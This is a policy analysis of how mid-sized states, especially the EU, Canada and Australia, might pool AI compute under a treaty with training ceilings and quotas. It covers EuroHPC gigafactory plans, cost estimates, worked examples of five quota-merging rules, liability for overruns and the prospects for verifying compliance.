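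### Testing the claim about the frontier

The *Blueprint* claims that bridge powers' existing, planned and "within-reach" machines would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, although keeping up would probably take much more investment. A rough test of this claim uses the 79,000 H100-equivalents in the six smaller G7 countries, and assumes that they all work together at 40 percent of peak speed and that an hour on an H100 costs $2.

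| Training run | Cost | Approximate FLOP | Time on the pooled machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (2025) | $480 million | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 4 months |
| Leading run of 2026, as projected | $1.1 billion | 8 × 10²⁶ | Nearly 10 months |
| Leading run of 2026, at the low end of a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive | $5 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | More than 3½ years |

The six countries could therefore have matched the leading training run of 2025 if they had managed to link their machines and used them for nothing else. They would have struggled to match the runs of 2026. The projected $1.1 billion also looks low. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) reports that Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster, though Anthropic could use it for more than one training run.

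The claim depends mostly on machines that Europe has not built yet. In 2025 the researchers expected five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the first at roughly mid-2028.

Their claim about talent also needs to be scaled down. They say that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left for California long ago, and the project would have to persuade them to come back.

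### How the EU shares its machines

The EU buys supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which dates from 2020 according to DW (2026). National governments match the EU's contributions. A EuroHPC JU presentation lists 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, part of a €2.6 billion investment. These centres give researchers and companies computing power for AI. The Jupiter supercomputer in Germany has 24,000 AI chips. If each is about as fast as an H100, Jupiter could train the five neighbours' 10²⁵ FLOP model in about 12 days.

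The gigafactories would be several times larger. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* gave them a legal basis in January 2026, and on 30 July EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven. The sizes below come from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the funding limits from eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, and the deadlines from EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

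| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum number of AI chips per site | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum EU funding per site | €500 million | €1 billion |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

If the EU paid the maximum everywhere, it would spend €5 billion. National governments would match that, and private investors would add at least €20 billion. But as Open Future points out, only about €1 billion of the EU's share is certain. The rest depends on the next long-term budget, which governments have not agreed on.

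Companies will build and run the sites, and public money will buy time on them. The EU may buy time worth up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment (Council of the European Union, 2025), and the host country's government must contribute at least as much as the EU. According to EuroHPC JU, the two receive a percentage of the site's total capacity for five years in return, and each government decides how to use its own share.

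Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and €4 billion worth of computing equipment. The EU and the host country could each buy €680 million of computing time. If they paid in proportion to the cost of the equipment, each would get 17 percent of the capacity, or the equivalent of 17,000 chips for five years. The companies could use or sell the remaining 66 percent.

A gigafactory may have sites in several countries, with each government paying only for the site on its own territory. A government that commits money but gets no site can still buy time on the others' machines, on terms set by the joint procurement. Four of the five neighbours would need a rule like this, because only one would host the data centre. The EU's formula is based entirely on money, but members of a compute bubble would also contribute quotas, so they would have to decide how much machine time a poor state with a large unused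 quota should get.

Eighteen EU members had signed the joint purchasing agreement by the launch, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that Portugal was preparing a bid for the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of national money for computing time and the same amount from EuroHPC JU. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a regional bid by Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton.

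In early December 2026, the gigafactories were still only plans. Bidding for the larger sites had just closed, and EuroHPC JU had given bidders for the smaller ones until February so that governments could finish their national budgets. It had not announced any winners.

### The cost of keeping up

The most likely members of a shared facility are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment (an American research institute), estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would require them to have about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H100, and to spend roughly $500 billion over four years.

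| Item | Cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Measures to keep voters and industry on side, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting compute until the new sites open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

At their minimum size, the seven gigafactories would together have 600,000 chips, a fifth of what Leicht thinks necessary. The EU and the host governments would control about a third of these, or 200,000 chips.

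The *Blueprint* replies in part that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier at much lower cost, and argues that a joint project could concentrate on promising new methods. But the low figures that circulate for Chinese models generally cover only the final training run, as Leicht notes. They leave out experiments, further training and the AI agents that now write much of a developer's code. Brookings favours a more modest project focused on robotics and industrial AI, but expects even that to take several hundred billion dollars. European governments could plausibly raise only tens of billions.

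The two plans also differ on whether a project that missed the frontier would be worthwhile. The *Blueprint* says it would still leave its members with trained staff, useful data and better infrastructure. Leicht thinks it would be pointless, because other countries can buy access to the best American models as long as the United States keeps selling it, and a model several months behind will not protect them if it stops.

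Second-best models are more useful than this implies. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A hospital or tax office that relied on one of them would have been much better off with a slightly weaker model of its own than with none. But that is an argument for having a reserve model, which a group of states could build for far less than $500 billion or base on someone else's published model.

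### Delay, disagreement and American pressure

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, a greater cost than if its electricity price doubled. Germany has the longest construction times of the countries they compare, while Finland and Canada build relatively quickly. A coalition could therefore save a lot of time by building in the fastest countries, but governments that pay usually want the jobs and the machines at home. Leicht accepts that some treasuries will insist on this, but responds to the general worry about speed by noting that Germany built liquefied natural gas terminals in ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

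Brookings considers fragmentation Europe's deeper problem. Governments compete over who will host the machines, whose company will lead, who will pay and whose data everyone will share. Its example of failure is Gaia-X, a European cloud project with many participants, little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product. The aircraft maker Airbus succeeded because it had its own finances, a clear duty to deliver and customers with binding orders. Brookings proposes that members of an AI coalition receive access in return for their contributions, and that a supermajority decide how to allocate major resources, so that no single government can dominate or block the rest.

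Members might also leave. Leicht worries that the United States could entice one of them, perhaps the United Kingdom, with large data centres and an exemption from export controls. To discourage this, members would commit most of their money at the start and lose it if they quit. The Kyoto Protocol similarly required bubbles to last for the whole commitment period, though less money was at stake.

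The United States could stop the project more directly by refusing to sell it chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, notes that even the EU's own sites will depend on American chips. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold things that American chip companies need, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Brookings warns that this threat would invite the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid, and recommends that the coalition stockpile chips and buy from several suppliers instead. A stockpile is safer, but it would help for only a few years before the chips went out of date.

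### Bargaining for access instead

Many analysts think that smaller states should seek access to American models rather than build their own. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the right strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models lead cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have strong reasons to restrict access, and the best protection may be to control something its AI industry cannot do without. Such leverage is useful in almost every scenario, whereas a jointly built frontier model would be a poor investment if cheap models turned out to be nearly as good.

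The bargain has several versions. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) want middle powers to compete on using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Chatham House describes a scenario in which a state commits fully to one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access. Forethought suggests that American allies help the United States beat China and secure continued access in return, but admits it is hard to see what Britain, for example, could do if the Americans broke their promise.

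*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the allies join the United States in one large public-private project. This would give them a share in frontier AI without having to catch up first. But it would also combine the world's largest stock of compute with the allies' own, which is the opposite of what a training ceiling is meant to do.

The best reply to those who would rely on access is that in June 2026 the government cut off institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks after Anthropic announced it was extending Mythos to them. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, adds that tying European industry to American AI companies would deepen its dependence. This is a good argument against relying on a single supplier, but it doesn't show that Europe needs its own frontier model, and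 Caffarra is scathing about the idea that frontier models are the source of all value.

Even Leicht doubts that governments will ever raise the $500 billion, and regards access deals as the best option for now. On present evidence, that seems right for a project aiming at parity with the United States. It is less convincing for smaller projects, which a group of states could afford while also negotiating for access.

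### Three aims under a training ceiling

Most users of the EU's machines want to run models, adapt existing ones or do research, and a training ceiling would hardly affect them. States that share a data centre for such work can count each job against the quota of the state that ordered it, so they need to merge quotas only if a single job is too big for one state's quota.

A group of states does need a bubble to train a model as large as the rules allow if each member's quota is below the ceiling. At $2 per H100-hour, a training run would cost about $14 million if the ceiling were 10²⁵ FLOP and about $1.4 billion if it were 10²⁷, not counting experiments, failed attempts and salaries. A coalition of mid-sized states could afford either. The public share of the 100,000-chip gigafactory in the example above could deliver 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months, even if its chips were no faster than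 H100s.

Parity with the largest powers is so expensive mainly because the largest training runs keep growing. Belfield thinks the leading run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 and require hundreds of billions of dollars. A ceiling on the size of training runs that also applied to the United States and China would stop that growth, and a coalition that reached the ceiling could train with as much compute in a single run as they could. The two countries would still have more chips for running models and for experiments that might lead to better algorithms. But the coalition could come much closer to parity than it could without a ceiling, and for a small fraction of Leicht's $500 billion.

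The main exception is models that already exist. Under a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, American companies would stay ahead if they could keep their present models, as Britain kept the *Hood* in 1922. Training Grok 4 took about 35 times that much compute, by the estimate above. The smaller states could not legally train an equal model, however many quotas they merged. The treaty would have to give them access to the existing models or forbid anyone to keep them, as in Miotti's draft.

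## Ten states pool their quotas: a worked example under five rules

The example below uses invented numbers to compare five rules for merging quotas. Ten states each hold a yearly quota of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, for a total of 3 × 10²⁴. Rules that include a ceiling set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, as in Scher and colleagues' draft. A state would have to pool its quota with at least three others to reach that ceiling.

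Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s do about 10²² FLOP in a week, assuming the chips use 8-bit numbers and reach half of their peak speed. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1,600 H100s a week. At the slower rate assumed for the five neighbours, it would take the same number of chips 18 days.

These are small amounts by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ten states' combined quota would be just enough to train it once. The comparison between rules would work the same way with larger numbers, because it depends on the ratio of the quotas to the ceiling.

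### The five rules

1. **No merging.** Each state trains alone, with at most 3 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. **Merging without a ceiling.** The ten can put everything into one run of 3 × 10²⁴.
3. **Merging with a ceiling on every run.** They can train three models of 10²⁴ each.
4. **Merging with a ceiling and a limit on transfers.** This is rule 3, except that a state can contribute only half of the quota it would not have used itself.
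5. **A licensed joint run.** The ceiling applies, but an international body can license one run above it. The run still uses up the states' quotas, so it can't exceed 3 × 10²⁴.

Merging may also increase the total amount of training. If each state alone would use 20 percent of its quota, the ten would use 6 × 10²³ FLOP between them. After a merger they could use all 3 × 10²⁴, five times as much. Under rule 4 the new total is

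total use = U + ½ × (S − U)

where U is what the states would have used anyway and S is their summed quotas. This comes to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Rule | Largest run allowed (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish it in a week | Total use, if each state alone would use 20% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No merging | 3 × 10²³ | 480 | 6 × 10²³ |
| 2. Merging, no ceiling | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4,800 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3. Merging with a ceiling | 10²⁴ | 1,600 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
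| 4. Ceiling and half of unused quota | 10²⁴ | 1,600 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 5. Licensed joint run | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4,800 | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Rule 4 reduces total use by 40 percent compared with rule 3, but the states can still train one model at the ceiling and a second with 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A limit on transfers therefore does little to restrict the size of the largest model. Without a ceiling, the states could train a single model with 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

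Rule 4 also requires someone to decide what a state would have used. Using past use, the obvious measure, gives states a reason to waste compute before they merge, since each extra FLOP they use adds half a FLOP to what they can contribute. A state that inflates its use from 20 to 60 percent of its quota raises its contribution from 1.8 × 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²³. A state that has never trained a model can contribute only 1.5 × 10²³.

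Rules 2 and 5 give the same figures, but under rule 5 outsiders see the plan before training starts and can refuse it or attach conditions.

### A large state joins

If a state with a quota of 10²⁵ takes the place of one of the ten, the group's total rises to 1.27 × 10²⁵.

| Largest run available to | Alone, no ceiling | Merged, rule 2 | Alone, with a ceiling | Merged, rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
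| The large state | 10²⁵ | 1.27 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Each small state | 3 × 10²³ | 1.27 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ |

The small states nominally gain far more under rule 2, since their largest run grows 42-fold while the large state's grows by 27 percent. But the large state supplies 79 percent of the compute and would probably demand control of the model. If it kept the weights and paid the others for their quotas, the small states would gain only money. The large state might not pay much, because if algorithms improve threefold a year, it could get the benefit of 27 percent more compute by waiting two and a half months.

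Under rule 3, the large state can't train a bigger model by merging. It can already train ten models at the ceiling each year, and the merged group could train 12. The nine small states don't need the large state, because their own 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP covers two runs at the ceiling, and this strengthens their bargaining position. A limit on any one member's share, like the one-third limit in the treaty on forces in Europe, would keep the large state out of the group under either rule.

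### The facility exceeds its total

Suppose the original ten states use 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, 10 percent more than their combined quota. The excess equals one state's entire quota. Under Kyoto's liability rule, each state would be responsible for its own published level, here 3 × 10²³ FLOP. To apply that, the treaty needs a rule for deciding which state's compute it was. The table shows three such rules, with Kyoto's later penalty of 1.3 times the excess.

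| The treaty attributes compute to | States in breach | Excess per state (FLOP) | Penalty per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state where the chips are | The host | 3 × 10²⁴ | 13 years' quota |
| All members in equal shares | All ten | 3 × 10²² | 13% of a year's quota |
| The state that ordered the work | One, if it ordered twice its share | 3 × 10²³ | 1.3 years' quota |

Kyoto attributed emissions to the country where they occurred. Applied to a shared data centre, that rule makes the host responsible for all the training, while the other nine states appear to have trained nothing. The group could cut the host's excess to 3 × 10²³ by publishing a level of 3 × 10²⁴ for the host and zero for the rest, but the host would still take all the blame for a joint decision.

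Charging the state that ordered the work is fair when each member runs separate jobs. It doesn't help with a joint run, because no single state ordered the last 10 percent. The operator's engineers, who may come from all ten countries, might have extended the run because the model was still improving, or repeated part of it after a hardware failure. One government might have voted against the extension and still received the better model.

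EU law leaves officials to decide similar cases individually. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a consortium has a model developed for it and puts it on the market, the coordinator is usually responsible, but sometimes the consortium itself is.

For a joint run, the best default is to divide the excess in proportion to the members' published shares, since every member benefits from the extra training. A treaty could excuse a member that voted against the extra training and gave up its copy of the model. It could also make the operator liable alongside the members, as the Kyoto Protocol did with regional organizations.

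None of this undoes the training, so inspectors would need to stop an overrun early. With 1,600 chips, the facility would do the extra 3 × 10²³ FLOP in just over two days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to count the chip-hours each customer uses and set warnings at fixed fractions of a limit. The companies wouldn't need to see the customer's code or data.

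The count also has to be accurate. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a 30 percent margin of error. By that standard, a facility that reported 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 3.9 × 10²⁴, and nobody would notice a 10 percent overrun. To be sure of complying, the ten states would have to keep their reported figure below 2.3 × 10²⁴. That margin is reasonable for the EU's purposes, because developers often have to estimate before training is complete, but a binding quota needs a more accurate measurement.

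### What counts as one run

Under rule 3, three runs of 10²⁴ are legal and one of 3 × 10²⁴ is not, although both use the same chips for the same time. Inspectors therefore need a definition of a single run.

Location is a poor test because a training run can be split among sites or moved between them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres. They expect at least some developers to be able to divide a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Limits on electricity supply also push developers to split runs. *PowerScale* (2026), a paper on saving energy in multi-site training, argues that no single site can reliably supply the power that large runs need. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model whose developers moved its training between regions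 several times to follow available chips.

*Thomson* also reports that chips scattered across regions were no substitute for one well-connected cluster, because training at scale needs fast links. But scattering the chips only makes training slower and more expensive, and a coalition that wanted to evade a ceiling might accept both. If the ten states trained one model of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP across ten national sites, an inspector who looked at each site separately would find 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training there, which is exactly what rule 1 allows each state.

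Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, without mentioning location. Their definition of a cluster covers chips in one location, chips with more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, and any other chips that work together over a network.

A definition also has to cover work done at different times. The European Commission adds up the compute that goes into a model from its first large training run onwards.

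| Counts towards the model's total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Later training by the same developer, or on its behalf | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating training data that isn't public, including data the developer discards | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| Training any earlier models whose weights the developer merges or starts from | Training a "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate |

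This would catch the simplest ways of evading a ceiling. If the ten states each trained a model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and averaged the weights, the merged model would count as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they took turns training one model, the fourth state would bring its total to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and exceed the ceiling.

The exclusions are riskier. The states could train several models separately and then train a final one to imitate them, and only the final stage and any private data generated for it would count. The final model would probably be weaker than one trained in a single run with all the compute, but it might be better than the ceiling was meant to allow. Leaving failed experiments out of a model's total is reasonable, but a national quota should include them, because otherwise a state could exceed its quota by calling its jobs experiments.

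Copies of a model raise another difficulty. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it adds more than a third of the original compute. Suppose the ten states train a model to the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, each takes a copy, and the next year each spends its whole quota on training its copy further. Each state would add 30 percent, which is just below the limit, so none would become responsible for its new version. Yet there would be ten different models, each trained with a total of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the ceiling. A treaty with a ceiling shouldn't use the Commission's rule to decide when a new run begins, because that rule determines who must document a model and manage its risks.

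Counting everything over a model's lifetime also has a drawback, because developers could never legally retrain a model that had reached the ceiling, even to repair a dangerous fault. The ten states could stop at 9 × 10²³ FLOP and keep the rest for repairs. Alternatively, the treaty could add a small allowance for later training, like the 10²³ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft, but that allowance would have to cover all later rounds combined.

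### What inspectors could confirm

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) finds that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses their contributions. It concludes that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that about five years of serious effort would probably make this possible. The ten members could therefore show one another that each had received its share of machine time well before they could prove to outsiders that no run had exceeded the ceiling.

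Inspectors would still have some useful evidence. Ansari, who rates the readiness of 20 tools, considers cloud companies' billing records usable now. These records show which chips a customer used and for how long. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work, and it is less accurate when several providers share the training. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not show whether three training jobs belonged to one model.

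Power meters can set a rough upper limit on the computing done. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 1,600 H100s draw about 1.6 megawatts, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use roughly 280 megawatt-hours. Ten times that much electricity would indicate a gross violation, but a 10 percent overrun would look like ordinary variation in chip efficiency.

A tamper-resistant counter on every chip would be more precise. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

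Until then, inspectors would depend mainly on declarations and spot checks. Scher and colleagues would require the training code, the data and a compute estimate before any run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could also demand copies of the model saved at different stages and rerun parts of the work. Comparing the weights at the start of a run with copies saved elsewhere could reveal that states were taking turns.

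*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking that declarations are complete by putting a device on a data centre's external cables. The device would send inspectors a digital fingerprint of everything that passed in or out, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later pick any fingerprint and have a secure facility check that the data behind it matched the declared work. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

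Those odds apply to records of traffic, not to FLOP, and a training job can use a lot of compute while sending little over the cables. But the device would still suit a pooled facility, because sites that train one model together have to exchange data, and members that want their own copies of the weights have to get them out of the building. Guards would have to make sure that nobody carried the weights out on a drive. The device exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version within months.

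Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites, because inspectors who can't tell what the chips are doing can have the whole building's power cut. This would work, but it would also stop permitted research, so a coalition would accept it only as a last resort.

Undeclared sites are the bigger problem. The ten states' facility would have far fewer than the 10,000 H100s that satellites can reliably spot. Each state could use up its own quota with ten H100s running all year, fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Ten states that secretly linked 16 chips each could finish a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven months, assuming slow connections didn't delay the training. Quotas this small are nearly impossible to check while states train separately, but a single declared facility makes checking much easier.

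### Would a ceiling make quotas unnecessary?

If inspectors can enforce a ceiling on model size, states that pool their compute cannot train a larger model than the treaty allows. Governments could then drop national quotas, stop arguing over how to divide them, and let any group of states share its machines.

But a ceiling alone allows a lot of training. A state with 100,000 H100s could complete more than eight runs of 10²⁴ every day, or about 3,000 a year, while the ten states with quotas could complete three. Many of the 3,000 runs would be experiments that might lead to better algorithms, which would weaken the ceiling. A large stock of chips also makes it easier to break out of the treaty. A government with 100,000 H100s could leave and finish a run of 10²⁶ in 12 days, while one with 1,600 would need two years.

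These are good reasons to limit totals, but FLOP quotas aren't always the best way. A quota leaves unused chips in place that a state could use if it quit the agreement. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists production limits, usage quotas and caps built into the hardware as separate tools.

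Quotas also provide a safety margin if inspectors make mistakes. If the ten states disguised one run as three, they could exceed the ceiling threefold at most. Without quotas, only their hardware would limit them. To keep this margin, the quotas must fall along with the ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the ceiling when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. If the ceiling fell threefold a year while the quotas stayed fixed, it would drop below a single state's quota of 3 × 10²³ after about 13 months. The quotas would then no longer affect the size of a run, and merging them would not allow a larger run.

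### Would a ban on mergers lock in the largest powers?

If quotas never changed, a ban would hold small states back permanently, by an amount that depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 10²⁴, the state with a quota of 10²⁵ could train models with 3.3 times as much compute as a small state, a lead equal to about 13 months of progress in algorithms. Without a ceiling, its largest run would be 33 times the size of a small state's, a lead of more than three years.

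Allowing mergers without a ceiling would not necessarily help the small states, because large states could merge too. Two large states with quotas of 10²⁵ FLOP each could train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost seven times what the ten small states could use together.

The objection to banning mergers is much stronger when there is a ceiling. Small states that merged could then train models only as large as those the biggest powers may already train, so model size would be hard to use as a justification for a ban. The remaining risk is theft, because three models with ten copies each would give thieves 30 sets of weights to target. Keeping the weights in one secure facility and giving members access to them would remove most of that risk without a ban.

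Even if small states could merge their quotas, they would not be fully equal to the large state, which could still train ten models a year to their three. Merging would also be of little use under Scher and colleagues' draft, because either American or Chinese inspectors could refuse approval for all three of the coalition's runs.
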